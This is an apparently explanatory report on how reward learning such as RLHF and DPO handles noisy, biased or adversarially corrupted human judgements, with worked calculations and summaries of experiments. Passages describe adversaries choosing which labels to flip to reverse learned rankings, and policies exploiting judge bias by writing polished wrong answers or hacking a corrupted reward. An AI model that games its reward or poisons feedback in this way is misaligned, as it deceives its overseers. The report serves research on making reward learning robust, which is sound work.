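# Modeling human overseers as noisy, biased or adversarial when learning from their feedback

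## Learning an objective from human judgements, and three ways the judgements can be wrong

In reward learning, a machine learning system learns its objective from human judgements instead of a programmer's formula. Developers use it when nobody can write the formula. For example, most people can tell which of two summaries is better, but few could write code that defines what makes it better. The best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), shapes the behavior of large language models, which generate the text in chatbots and coding assistants.

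The overseer, the person or group whose judgements train the system, may judge wrongly because they are tired, misread an answer, or give too much credit to a confident tone. A learning algorithm therefore needs an overseer model, an assumption about how the overseer's judgements depend on what is truly better. Most algorithms assume that the overseer errs at random. Some assume that the errors lean in particular directions. Others assume nothing about direction and guard against whichever errors would do the most harm. The choice matters for safety because algorithms with different overseer models can learn different objectives from the same judgements.

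### From comparisons to a policy

RLHF starts from a language model that has already learned to continue text and, usually, to imitate a set of good answers written by people. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the data collected next with the example of a student who wants help with an email to a professor about a late assignment. One candidate answer is courteous, offers a reason and promises a new date. The other advises the student to claim to be busy and let the professor deal with it. An annotator, meaning an overseer whose job is labelling data, marks the courteous answer as better. Many thousands of such records, each with a prompt, a winner and a loser, make up a preference dataset. Developers collect comparisons because people find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one, and because qualities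 like politeness or tone have no single correct answer to imitate (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

The developers then fit a reward model, a network that gives any answer to any prompt a numerical score. They often build it from the language model, replacing the layer that outputs words with one that outputs a single number. They assume that each answer has a true reward, its quality by the intended standard, which nobody observes directly, and that the annotator's choice depends on the difference between the two answers' true rewards. In the standard version, the annotator picks answer A over answer B with probability σ(r(A) − r(B)), where r is the true reward and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) converts any difference into a number between 0 and 1. The probability of picking A is 50% when the rewards are equal, 73.1% when A's reward is 1 unit higher, and 95.3%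 when it is 3 units higher.

Fitting means searching for the scores that make the recorded judgements most probable. For each candidate reward function, the algorithm computes the probability of every recorded choice and adds up the logarithms to get the log-likelihood of the data. Suppose annotators saw the same two answers 100 times and chose A 73 times. If the gap between the two scores were 0, each choice would be a coin flip and 73 votes for A would be improbable. If the gap were 3, the 27 votes for B would be very improbable. The best fit is a gap of about 1, where the formula predicts that annotators choose A 73% of the time. The predictions depend only on gaps, so adding 10 to every score would not change them, and comparisons therefore cannot reveal the absolute level of reward.

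The last step is to train the policy, which is the language model seen as a rule for choosing answers. The policy produces answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm raises the probability of answers that scored well. These scores are the observed reward, which may differ from the true reward. Because the reward model is imperfect, developers normally subtract a penalty, with weight τ, for drifting away from the starting model. In the exact solution given by Zeng and colleagues, the best policy multiplies the starting probability of each answer by e^(r/τ), where r is the answer's learned reward, and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. If one answer's learned reward is 1 unit higher than another's, its probability relative to the other grows by a factor of about 2.7 when τ is 1, and about 22,000 when τ is 0.1. With a weak penalty, a modest error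 in the scores can therefore make the policy almost certain to choose the wrong answer.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. The same solution that gives the best policy in terms of the rewards can be inverted, so the policy's own probabilities imply a reward gap between any two answers. DPO puts this implied gap into the likelihood, but still uses the same formula for how an annotator chooses.

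### Where the overseer model enters

That formula, the probability of a judgement given the true reward, contains everything the algorithm assumes about the person. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) treats nearly every type of feedback as a choice from a set of possible labels, and explains that learning can't start without a mathematical model relating that choice to the reward function. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) had already generalized this idea by treating comparisons, demonstrations, spoken instructions and other signals as choices that approximately maximize reward. Without such a model, a record that A beat B carries no information about the reward, because an overseer who reliably picked the worse answer would leave the same record as a reliable overseer with the opposite values.

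In the earlier example of 73 wins out of 100, the standard formula gives a reward gap of 1 unit. If the algorithm instead assumes that choices follow reward half as strongly (a rationality parameter β of 0.5, where 0 would mean guessing), the same count implies a gap of 2 units. If it assumes that annotators add 1 unit to whichever answer is longer, and A was longer, the count implies that the two answers are equally good. All three versions fit the data perfectly, and more votes on the same pair would not help to choose among them because each predicts the same 73%.

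Developers usually fix β at one value for every annotator and every judgement. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, point out that the algorithm then treats every departure from the reward as uniform random noise, although psychologists have documented judgement errors that recur in particular contexts. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, consider this approximation reasonable when annotators share an understanding of what they are rating, hold stable views, and use an interface that does not distort those views. Disagreement is then mostly random error, and averaging recovers the signal. They expect many comparisons with a clear difference in quality to meet these conditions, but are much less confident about political neutrality, harmfulness or emotional support. In two real preference datasets, they found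 systematic inconsistency that did not cancel out.

### What decides where the errors fall

The same notation covers all three overseer models. For comparison i, let Lᵢ be the label the overseer would have given under the standard formula, and let the switch cᵢ equal 1 if something reverses that label and 0 otherwise. The overseer models differ in what sets cᵢ. The learner sees only the resulting label. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) describes errors as an honest judgement followed by a possible flip, and *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) uses the same construction for an adversary.

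With random noise, chance determines which judgements are wrong. In the simplest case, every label has the same probability η of being flipped, whatever the answers contain. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) calls this random classification noise, the textbook term. An overseer who follows the standard formula also makes random errors, more often on close calls than on easy ones. These errors still count as random noise because their probability depends only on the true rewards, not on the answers' length, tone or topic.

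With systematic bias, the chance that a label is switched depends on the item x, so the constant η becomes a function η(x). An annotator who overrates long answers, for example, will repeatedly make mistakes when the wrong answer is the long one. Researchers who study label errors call this instance-dependent noise, so "noise" in their titles often includes what this field calls bias. *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020) found that most robust training methods of the time handled only errors unrelated to an item's features, because errors that depend on those features were harder to model. *Beyond Class-Conditional Assumption* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2020) introduced a statistical test of whether label errors are independent of an item's features, and concluded that errors in real-world data were unlikely to be.

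Labels can still be usable when their error rate depends on the item. For example, annotators may be more careless with long documents but still be right more often than not. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) gives the condition for yes-or-no labels. For every item, the probability that a true yes is labeled no and the probability that a true no is labeled yes must sum to less than 1. If the sum is below 1 only on average, labels for some items may favor the wrong answer, and collecting more labels for those items makes the learner more confident in that answer.

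With adversarial corruption, an adversary flips the judgements whose reversal would most damage the learned result. The number of flips must be limited, because otherwise no conclusion would follow from any data. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* caps the total number of flips and lets the adversary inspect each honest judgement before deciding whether to flip it. The cap, written as a share of all judgements, is the corruption budget, ε.

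Authors give their adversaries different powers, and Diochnos distinguishes adversaries that can choose which examples to corrupt from those that cannot. In one classical model, a coin toss decides which examples the adversary may act on, and the adversary decides only whether to flip those labels. A learner that has enough data and knows an upper bound on how often the adversary may act can cope with any rate below one half, just as it can with random flips. In what Diochnos classes as poisoning, the adversary has a budget and picks the examples too. Both adversaries are hostile, but the second can make learners that tolerate the first fail, even on a small budget, because it can choose the examples.

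Modeling errors as adversarial is a way to handle errors whose pattern is unknown. It does not imply that the overseer is malicious or that the worst case will occur. Konstantinov and Lampert (2021), in *Fairness-Aware PAC Learning from Corrupted Data*, take this approach because noise, human biases and malicious agents can all corrupt a dataset, and they want to favor no single explanation. A system that works against a strong adversary will also work under any milder circumstances the model covers. *Rank-Variance Scores for Importance Sampling and Data Pruning under Label Contamination* (2026) treats uniform flips and ordinary human label noise as the work of an adversary with no strategy. An annotator who honestly prefers fluent prose can produce the same labels that a saboteur might have chosen. However, a guarantee that must hold for every placement of the errors is usually weaker than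 one that relies on knowing something about them.

### Measuring whether the result is safe

To compare overseer models one needs to say what a good outcome is, and researchers use several yardsticks that can disagree.

The most readily available measure is error in the learned reward. One can measure this error by the average distance between learned and true reward gaps, or by ranking accuracy, which is the share of test comparisons in which the reward model scores the better answer higher. Developers like ranking accuracy because it requires only labelled comparisons, not the true reward. But when the test labels come from the same overseer as the training labels, a reward model that has learned the overseer's mistakes scores higher for reproducing them.

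A second measure is the true reward that the policy earns after training. Liu and colleagues explain why a small average error in the reward model does not guarantee that this reward will be high. Optimization selects the answers with the highest learned scores, so the result depends on the true quality of those answers, which may be exactly the ones the reward model overrates. The policy may also come to write answers that were rare or absent in the comparison data, where nobody has checked the scores. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the pattern that can follow, in which the learned reward keeps rising while true preference levels off or falls.

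A reward model's accuracy on a benchmark can be a poor predictor of the quality of the policy trained against it. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) trained the same starting policy against each of 17 reward models and then rated the results. Accuracy on one benchmark, M-RewardBench, explained less than a tenth of the variation in policy quality, and the relationship was not statistically significant. Accuracy on another benchmark, CARE, explained more than 60%. So accuracy can predict the outcome, provided the test comparisons resemble the ones that matter later, but a developer may not know in advance which comparisons will matter.

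Part of the explanation is that some errors in the reward model matter more than others. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) analyzed mathematically how a simplified policy shifts its probabilities during training. Wrong scores below the policy's starting average usually did no harm, unless they fell on the best answer. Wrong scores on answers that the starting policy almost never produced barely changed the outcome. Underrating a mediocre answer could even speed up progress, because a policy can otherwise get stuck on mediocre answers for a long time. However, their theorem about improbable answers requires a starting probability that shrinks exponentially with the length of training, so a wrong score that is harmless in a short run may do harm in a longer one.

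The most demanding measure is worst-case regret. Regret is the true reward a learner loses compared with the best policy that knew the truth from the start. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) defines the worst case as the largest regret over every combination of environment, true reward and corruption that the assumptions allow. Its examples include a house robot whose reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and reports the maximum, and a boat in a racing game that circled a lagoon hitting the same targets while it lost the race. Averaging repeated observations removes random noise because the noisy reward is right on average, but it can't correct the sensor in the shower, which reads the maximum every time. Worst-case regret can also rise when a modeler allows for more kinds of corruption, even if the actual overseer has not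 changed.

### An example with polished answers

The following example illustrates the differences, using figures calculated for this report. Each pair of answers contains one right answer and one wrong answer, and the right answer's true reward is 1 unit higher. An overseer who follows the standard formula picks the right answer 73.1% of the time. The example assumes enough comparisons to make sampling error negligible.

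First, suppose that a random 20% of the labels are flipped. Right answers then win 0.8 × 73.1% + 0.2 × 26.9% = 63.9% of the time. Fitting a reward model to these labels with the standard formula gives a gap of 0.57 units instead of 1. The gap is too small, but its sign is correct on every pair, as it would be for any flip rate below one half.

This time there are no random flips, but in 20% of the pairs the wrong answer is polished, meaning fluent, confident and well laid out. Polish adds nothing to true reward, but the overseer values it at 2 units. In a polished pair, the wrong answer therefore appears to lead by 1 unit, and the right answer wins only 26.9% of the time. Right answers again win 63.9% of all comparisons. A reward model that can detect polish fits the plain pairs exactly, but in the polished pairs it scores the wrong answer 1 unit higher than the right one.

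Finally, an adversary could start with the original, unbiased labels and flip some of them. Polished pairs make up 20% of the data, and the labels favor the right answer in 73.1% of those pairs. To make every polished pair favor the wrong answer, the adversary would need to flip 14.6% of all labels.

| Source of error | Right answers win, all pairs | Fitted gap, plain pairs | Fitted gap, polished pairs |
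|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the standard formula | 73.1% | 1 | 1 |
| 20% of labels flip at random | 63.9% | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Polish worth 2 units to the overseer | 63.9% | 1 | −1 |
| Adversary flips 14.6% of labels | 58.5% | 1 | Falls without limit, since the right answer never wins |

The random flips and the preference for polished answers make right answers win at the same rate, so that rate alone can't distinguish them. But a reward model trained on the randomly flipped judgements always ranks the answers correctly, while one trained on the biased judgements is reliably wrong on a recognizable class of answers.

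Some of the usual checks make the biased dataset look better than the randomly flipped one. The average error in the fitted gap is 0.43 units under random flips and 0.40 under the taste for polish. Testing on fresh labels from the same overseer is more misleading. The reward model fitted to random flips agrees with 63.9% of them, while the one fitted to biased labels agrees with 73.1% because it has learned to predict the bias. Checking whether labels stay informative on each item does reveal the problem. On polished pairs, the two flip probabilities are each 0.731 and add up to 1.46. Averaging over all pairs hides this, because the sum is then only 0.72.

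A policy that takes the higher-scoring answer from each pair loses no true reward when some judgements are flipped at random, but loses an average of 0.2 units per question when the judge favours polish. If the policy can write its own answers, and learns to produce polished wrong ones wherever right ones are hard to find, it loses a full unit on each of those questions, however common polish was in the training data. The bias does harm because the reward model can detect polish and so learns to reward it. A cruder model that couldn't detect polish would have fitted a single gap of 0.57 to every pair and ranked them all correctly.

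The adversary also flips more labels than it needs to, at 14.6%. Flipping 9.2% of all labels would reproduce the biased overseer's win rates exactly, and flipping anything above 4.6% would reverse the majority on polished pairs, which is enough to reverse the sign. Flipping 20% of labels at random did not harm the ranking, but an adversary that could choose which 20% to flip could reverse the ranking on about 86% of all pairs, provided the reward model could distinguish the targeted pairs from the rest.

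Experiments with real preference data agree with the random case. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) replaced growing shares of the training labels with arbitrary ones and tested the resulting reward models on clean comparisons. With a quarter of the labels arbitrary, the score on a standard benchmark was 0.804, close to the score without added noise. With half arbitrary it was 0.757, and it dropped to 0.532 only when every label was arbitrary. These are ranking scores and don't measure how a policy trained on such reward models would behave, but they suggest that learning can tolerate a large amount of error if it is spread evenly.

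Diochnos proves a general counterpart to the polished pairs for deliberately placed errors. The task is to label strings of zeros and ones by a rule that depends only on how many ones a string contains, and the learner adopts the majority label it sees for each count. An adversary picks a group of counts and flips just over half of the labels there. The adversary can make the learner wrong on 10% of all strings by corrupting slightly more than 5% of the labels, and a larger sample does not help. The proof assumes that all labels are correct before the attack. If the overseer already errs at random and is right 73.1% of the time, the adversary has to flip less than a quarter of the labels in the targeted group instead of half, because more than a quarter are already wrong.

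## The noisy overseer

Researchers call an overseer who follows the standard formula Boltzmann-rational, because the formula has the same form as Ludwig Boltzmann's rule for how gas particles spread over energy levels. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, list Boltzmann rationality among the three most common models for inferring what someone wants from what they do.

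### The choice rule

When a Boltzmann-rational overseer chooses from a set of options, the probability of picking an option c is proportional to e^(βr(c)), where r(c) is the option's true reward and β is the rationality parameter. Dividing by the sum over all the options makes the probabilities add up to one:

P(c) = e^(βr(c)) / Σ e^(βr(c′))

If three summaries have rewards of 2, 1 and 0 and β is 1, the overseer picks the best one 66.5% of the time, the middle one 24.5% and the worst 9.0%. When β is 0, each summary has a one-in-three chance, and as β grows, the chance of picking the best approaches 100%. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) applies the same rule to people who demonstrate a task, compare two robot routes, or press a stop button. For the stop button, the options are the moments when the person could have pressed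 it.

With two options, dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by e^(βr(A)) gives:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(r(A) − r(B))))

Statisticians call this the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 as a way to rank items from paired comparisons. The standard formula in RLHF is the same model with β fixed at 1.

DPO relies on it too, with the reward gap that the policy's own probabilities imply. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, write out the algebra: an answer's reward is τ times the logarithm of the factor by which training has changed its probability, plus a term that depends only on the prompt and so cancels in the gap. (Papers on DPO usually write the penalty weight τ as β, but it has nothing to do with the rationality parameter.)

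The table gives the probability that the overseer picks the better of two options.

| Reward gap | β = 0.5 | β = 1 | β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 51.2% | 52.5% | 62.2% |
| 1 | 62.2% | 73.1% | 99.3% |
| 3 | 81.8% | 95.3% | over 99.9% |

### Why more judgements recover the ranking

Under this rule, mistakes become rarer as the gap between the options grows, and for any β above zero the overseer picks the better option more than half the time, however small the gap. The formula does not include the assumption that errors in separate judgements are independent. Learning algorithms add it when they sum the log probabilities of those judgements.

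Together, these assumptions mean that majority voting reduces errors. If two answers are 1 unit apart and β is 1, a single annotator picks the worse one 26.9% of the time, but a majority of 11 annotators picks it only 4.8% of the time. Unless the annotators share a bias, this error rate keeps shrinking toward zero as the panel grows. If the gap is only 0.1, it takes about 1,100 votes to reach the same 4.8% error rate.

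Developers rarely collect even 11 votes on a pair. Training a reward model pools evidence across pairs, so a thousand judgements about different emails can together show how much courtesy is worth. For a policy whose log probabilities are a weighted sum of d features, Chowdhury and colleagues prove that the error in the weights shrinks in proportion to √(d/n), where n is the number of comparisons. Halving the error therefore takes four times as much data. Their guarantee requires comparisons that vary along every feature, because the value of courtesy can't be learned from pairs that never differ in it.

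### What choices leave open

The table shows 62.2% twice, once for a gap of 1 with β at 0.5 and once for a gap of 0.1 with β at 5. The formula depends only on the product of β and the gap, so we cannot separate β from the gap using choices alone, as in the earlier example of 73 wins out of 100.

This ambiguity is sometimes harmless. Skalse and Abate prove that multiplying a reward function by a positive constant leaves the ordering of all policies unchanged, so a learner that gets only the scale wrong can still identify the best policy. But the scale matters when training penalizes the policy for drifting from the starting model, because doubling every reward then has the same effect on the trained policy as halving τ. It also matters when the learner combines people or types of feedback with different values of β, because β then determines how much weight each should get.

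One way to measure β is to give people a goal that the learner already knows. Ghosal and colleagues did this in simulated grid worlds, with four known reward functions and five pieces of feedback on each. They then used the fitted β to learn an unknown reward from five more pieces of feedback, and did about as well as with the true β. Assuming the default value of 1 gave much worse results when the simulated person was very noisy.

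The same experiments showed that overestimating β does more harm than underestimating it. Suppose someone picks an option that is 1 unit worse than the alternative. Under the true reward function, that choice has a probability of 37.8% if β is 0.5, 26.9% if β is 1, and 0.7% if β is 5. If the learner assumes a β of 5, a single mistake is strong evidence against the true reward function, and the learner will favor another one that makes the mistake look deliberate. Assuming a low β does no similar harm when the person never errs, because the true reward function is then among the best-fitting ones whatever β the learner assumes. Ghosal and colleagues therefore advise guessing a low β.

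That advice doesn't carry over directly to RLHF. Ghosal and colleagues' learner weighed a fixed list of 1,000 candidate reward functions, so a low β left it more uncertain. A reward network can instead rescale its scores. If a developer sets β to 0.5 instead of 1, the network fits gaps between scores that are twice as large, and with τ unchanged the policy moves further from its starting point. The developer would also have to raise τ to get the caution they describe.

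β also affects which questions are worth asking. In the same simulations, demonstrations were the more informative type of feedback when β was high, but comparisons were more informative when it was low, even though both came from people with the same β.

### A constant chance of a wrong label

A slip of the mouse is as likely on an easy pair as on a hard one, and the Boltzmann rule has no room for that. The usual way to add it is the constant flip probability η, applied after the overseer has chosen by the standard formula. If g is the true reward gap in A's favor, the dataset records a win for A with probability

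(1 − η)σ(g) + ησ(−g) = η + (1 − 2η)σ(g)

With η at 10%, the better answer never wins more than 90% of the time, however much better it is. The standard formula predicts a 90% win rate at a gap of 2.2 units, so a learner that uses it without accounting for the flips will never fit a larger gap. The ranking stays correct, as it did in the earlier example where 20% flips shrank a gap of 1 unit to 0.57, but large differences in quality look much like moderate ones.

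Chowdhury and colleagues correct for this by changing the loss, the quantity that training minimizes. Let L(A) be the ordinary loss when the record shows a win for A, and L(B) the loss when it shows a win for B. The aim is to find corrected losses M(A) and M(B) whose average over the random flips equals the loss on the unflipped label:

(1 − η)M(A) + ηM(B) = L(A)

(1 − η)M(B) + ηM(A) = L(B)

Multiplying the upper equation by (1 − η) and the lower one by η, then subtracting, removes M(B). What is left on M(A) is (1 − η)² − η², which equals 1 − 2η, so

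M(A) = [(1 − η)L(A) − ηL(B)] / (1 − 2η)

With η at 20%, the corrected loss is 1.33 times the loss for the recorded label minus 0.33 times the loss for the opposite label. In the earlier example, where right answers won 63.9% of the recorded comparisons, this loss is lowest at a gap of exactly 1 unit.

A popular alternative, conservative DPO, has a plus sign where this formula has a minus, and it does not divide by 1 − 2η. It treats each label as partly true and partly false, which discourages overconfidence but moves the estimate away from the true gap. In the same example, it would shrink the fitted gap from 0.57 to 0.34. Another option is to put the flip formula directly into the likelihood. With enough data, this also recovers the true gap of 1, since 0.2 + 0.6 × 73.1% is 63.9%.

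All of these corrections need η. A single win rate isn't enough to estimate it, because 63.9% fits a gap of 1 with 20% flips just as well as a gap of 0.57 with none. Very easy pairs can help, since their error rate approaches η as the gap grows. Chowdhury and colleagues assume in their theorems that the learner knows η, but in practice they choose it by cross-validation, trying several values and keeping the one that does best on held-out data. The correction also requires η to be below one half and the same for every pair. If annotators err 5% of the time on short answers and 35% of the time on long ones, correcting for 20% overcorrects the short answers and undercorrects the long ones.

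Even when η is correct, the correction makes wrong labels push the policy harder in the wrong direction. In ordinary DPO, each comparison pushes the policy with a weight between 0 and 1, which shrinks as the policy comes to agree with the label. The correction adds a constant η/(1 − 2η), or 2 when η is 40%, to that weight. Only the larger number of right labels makes up for the stronger push from wrong ones. To reach the same guaranteed performance as with noise-free labels, the learner needs about 1/(1 − 2η)² times as many comparisons: 1.6 times as many at a flip rate of 10%, 2.8 times at 20%, and 25 times at 40%.

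Chowdhury and colleagues tested the method on writing positive completions of film reviews, with an automatic sentiment classifier as the true reward. They kept only pairs with a clear difference in score, flipped 40% of the labels, and trained GPT-2 large, a small language model, on 10,000 comparisons. After 1,000 steps, the average reward was 0.88 with ordinary DPO, 0.83 with conservative DPO, and 0.99 with the corrected version, the same as training on clean labels. When they trained a separate reward model and then used reinforcement learning, the correction raised the result from 0.78 to 0.94, still below 0.99. The test favored the correction because the labels were flipped in the pattern it assumes.

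### How random error scales the reward

Some overseers judge one answer at a time, giving a reward of 1 if they accept it and 0 if they reject it. They can make two kinds of random error: accepting a wrong answer (a false positive) or rejecting a right one (a false negative). Let FP be the share of wrong answers they accept, and FN the share of right answers they reject.

A right answer then earns 1 − FN on average, and a wrong answer earns FP. The difference between them is

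J = 1 − FP − FN

Without errors the difference would be 1, so random error multiplies the learning signal by J, which statisticians call Youden's index. False positives also add FP to the average reward of every answer, right or wrong. This constant usually cancels because most training algorithms compare an answer with the average of other answers to the same question. Gupta and Joshi (2026) give this derivation in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of reward errors, and note that it is exact when the algorithm only subtracts the average. When the overseer flips both kinds of verdict at the same rate η, J equals 1 − 2η, the factor in the corrected DPO loss.

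An overseer with 10% false positives and 20% false negatives has a J of 0.7. One who approves 60% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones has a J of 0, so the approvals carry no information. If an overseer approves 30% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones, J is −0.2, and training on the approvals makes the policy worse. The previous section required the two error rates to sum to less than 1 on every item, which is the same as requiring J to be above 0 on each.

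Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what this means for the whole course of training. They studied a simplified version of group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that generates several answers to each question, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. If p is the probability that the policy gives a wrong answer, it changes over time at the rate

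−k × (J/s) × p²(1 − p)²

where k is the learning rate and s is the standard deviation of the observed reward. Everything in the formula except J is positive, so the sign of J alone decides the direction. Above zero, wrong answers die out and the policy ends up as accurate as it would have been with perfect rewards. At zero, p doesn't change except by chance. Below zero, wrong answers take over. The title refers to this result: as long as J is positive, random error affects the rate of learning and not its fate.

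Rad and colleagues estimate that a J of 0.5 roughly doubles the number of training steps, but their equations imply a larger delay late in training. With perfect rewards, the remaining error eventually falls as the inverse square of the number of steps, so cutting it tenfold takes about three times as many steps. Any false negatives slow this to the inverse of the number of steps, so the same cut takes ten times as many. The analysis also assumes that the policy sometimes produces right answers, since there is otherwise nothing to reinforce, and that every wrong answer has the same chance of passing. The second assumption excludes errors that the policy can learn to trigger, which behave quite differently.

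They checked the prediction by training Qwen-2.5-3B, a small open-weight language model, to write Python programs using rewards they had corrupted. Accuracy on new problems rose when J was above zero and fell when it was below. The type of error also mattered. In the figures that Gupta and Joshi collected from this study, a model trained with a J of 0.3 scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 for clean rewards. The simplified theory predicts the same final accuracy in all three cases only if training runs long enough, and these runs covered the data just twice.

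The derivation of J also gives a corrected reward, (observed reward − FP) / J, which averages 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones. With 10% false positives and 20% false negatives, an approval becomes 1.29 and a rejection −0.14. Sumyk and Kosovan (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation*, used this formula to train agents that operate desktop software. A vision-language model judged from the final screenshot whether the agent had finished the task. They measured the model's error rates separately for macOS, Windows and Linux, using tasks with known outcomes that were not in the training set. Success rates averaged 5.1 percentage points higher with the corrected rewards than with the raw ones.

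The correction only shifts and stretches the reward, so it can't change which of two answers scores higher on average. It can restore the size of the signal and put tasks with different error rates on a common scale. Gupta and Joshi explain that GRPO's normalization would cancel the correction, so researchers who use it with GRPO apply it after normalizing.

### Training on randomly wrong rewards

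In several studies from 2025 and 2026, researchers trained language models on deliberately corrupted rewards. Most of these studies used automatic checkers, which compare the model's final answer with an answer key or run its code against tests. This allows exact control of the error rate, but the results don't directly show how human annotators' mistakes affect training.

In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained models on 57,000 mathematics problems and reversed the checker's verdicts on a random share of them, so that wrong answers to those problems earned a reward and right answers earned nothing. With 40% of problems reversed, Qwen2.5-7B still rose from about 5% to a peak of 72.02% on MATH-500, a set of 500 test problems, compared with 75.85% without noise. Training collapsed when 50% were reversed.

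The theory predicts slow learning at a flip rate of 40%, where J is 0.2, and no learning at 50%, where J is 0. It doesn't explain why another model, Llama-3.1-8B, fell to 0% on MATH-500 with 30% of questions reversed, where J is higher, at 0.4. Lv and colleagues attribute the difference to Llama's weaker reasoning and conclude that only models that already reason well tolerate this much noise.

The harm from errors also seems to depend on whether they affect whole questions or single answers. Lv and colleagues reversed the verdicts on whole questions because they expected errors on single answers to do little more than slow training down. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, whose results Gupta and Joshi summarize, found that errors on single answers did more harm in programming tasks. Reversing every verdict in up to 15% of answer groups kept the best validation reward within 2 points of a run without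 added errors, while reversing 10% of individual verdicts lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points. Group-based training may explain this. If all 16 answers to a hard question are wrong and the checker reverses all 16 verdicts, the answers still have equal rewards and the policy learns nothing. If it reverses only one verdict, that wrong answer's reward is almost four standard deviations above the group's mean, and the policy learns to imitate it.

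The 72% figure may not show how well learning in general withstands noise. In another experiment, Lv and colleagues ignored the answers and rewarded phrases such as "First I need to". Qwen2.5-7B still peaked at 70.21%, although its accuracy later declined as its reasoning grew too long to finish. Most of the gain therefore didn't depend on knowing which answers were right, and training mainly brought out abilities the model already had. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reports that gains from noisy or random rewards on Qwen2.5 models did not transfer to Llama or to OLMo, another open model. Some of the test problems may also have been in the training data. According to Gupta and Joshi, the related model Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of their text, while Llama-3.1-8B could complete 3.8%.

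Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, argue that random reversals are the wrong test. A real checker applies fixed rules, so when the answer key is wrong, the checker rejects the right answer every time and rewards one particular wrong answer. They replaced correct keys with wrong answers that the model itself had produced. In an earlier dataset of this kind, which had made such errors look nearly harmless, at least 16% of the supposedly wrong answers were right. After removing those, Zhu and Kang found that accuracy fell by 1.5% when a tenth of the keys were wrong and by 9.8% when all of them were. With half the keys wrong, five improved training algorithms, including a noise correction of the kind derived above, did no better than plain GRPO.

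These findings are consistent with the theory of random error, which assumes that errors don't depend on the question, but they limit how far it applies to real checkers. The same is true of Zhu and Kang's results on a dataset of database queries. They found and corrected human labeling errors in 62% of a sample, and training on the original labels gave 5% to 12% lower accuracy than training on the corrected ones.

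The experiment closest to ordinary RLHF is also by Lv and colleagues. They trained reward models on human ratings of helpfulness and stopped training early to get less accurate ones. The policy trained with an 85% accurate reward model beat the one trained with a 75% accurate model by only a net 4% of comparisons, but it beat the one trained with a 65% accurate model by about 25%. The experiment doesn't isolate random error, because a partly trained reward model is likely to make systematic mistakes. The weaker reward models also scored all answers more similarly, so the policy had less signal to learn from.

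### The cost of harmless noise

Even when unlimited data and training would eliminate random error, a developer with a limited budget has to buy more votes to reduce it. In the earlier voting example, 11 annotators were enough to bring the majority's error on a 1-unit gap below 5%. If 40% of their votes were also flipped at random, it would take about 310. The smallest differences in quality are the first to become undetectable, because they already need the most votes. Differences are also hard to detect on rare kinds of question, which have few judgements to average.

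A penalty for drifting from the starting model can make the loss permanent. Suppose the starting policy answers a question correctly half the time, right answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0, and τ is 0.25. With perfect rewards, the best policy under the penalty multiplies the odds of a right answer by e^(1/0.25), or about 55, and is right 98% of the time. If J is 0.2, the average observed reward is only 0.2 higher for right answers than for wrong ones, so the odds grow by a factor of 2.2 and the best policy is right 69% of the time. Longer training won't help, because that policy is already optimal for the noisy rewards and the penalty.

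Gupta and Joshi report that El Mansouri and colleagues trained several models with random flips, a fixed number of passes through the data and a drift penalty. The models lost between 0.2 and 30.7 points. Part of this loss may be due to leaving out clipping, a standard limit on how far the policy can move in one update. Restoring it in a short test raised the score under noise by about 6 points.

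Dividing the reward by J would bring the optimum in the example back to 98%, but it would also magnify the random error. If the low J came from flipping 40% of verdicts, a corrected approval would be worth 3 and a corrected rejection −2, so a wrong answer approved by mistake would receive three times the reward a right answer should get. The variance of the reward would rise by a factor of 25, and the learner would need 25 times as many judgements to average out the error.

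## The biased overseer, and what happens when bias is mistaken for noise

More judgements reduce random error, but they only make a learner more certain of a consistent error. Suppose every annotator gives b units of extra credit to any answer with a certain feature, such as a bulleted list. Let φ be 1 for answers that have the feature and 0 for the rest. The annotator then picks A over B with probability

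σ([r(A) + bφ(A)] − [r(B) + bφ(B)])

This is the standard formula with r + bφ in place of r. Bradley–Terry fitting finds the scores that make the judgements most probable, so with enough data it arrives at r + bφ, and the bias becomes part of the reward. The formula then fits the data perfectly, so no unexplained pattern remains to alert the developer. DPO learns the bias in the same way.

### From a small shift to a large one

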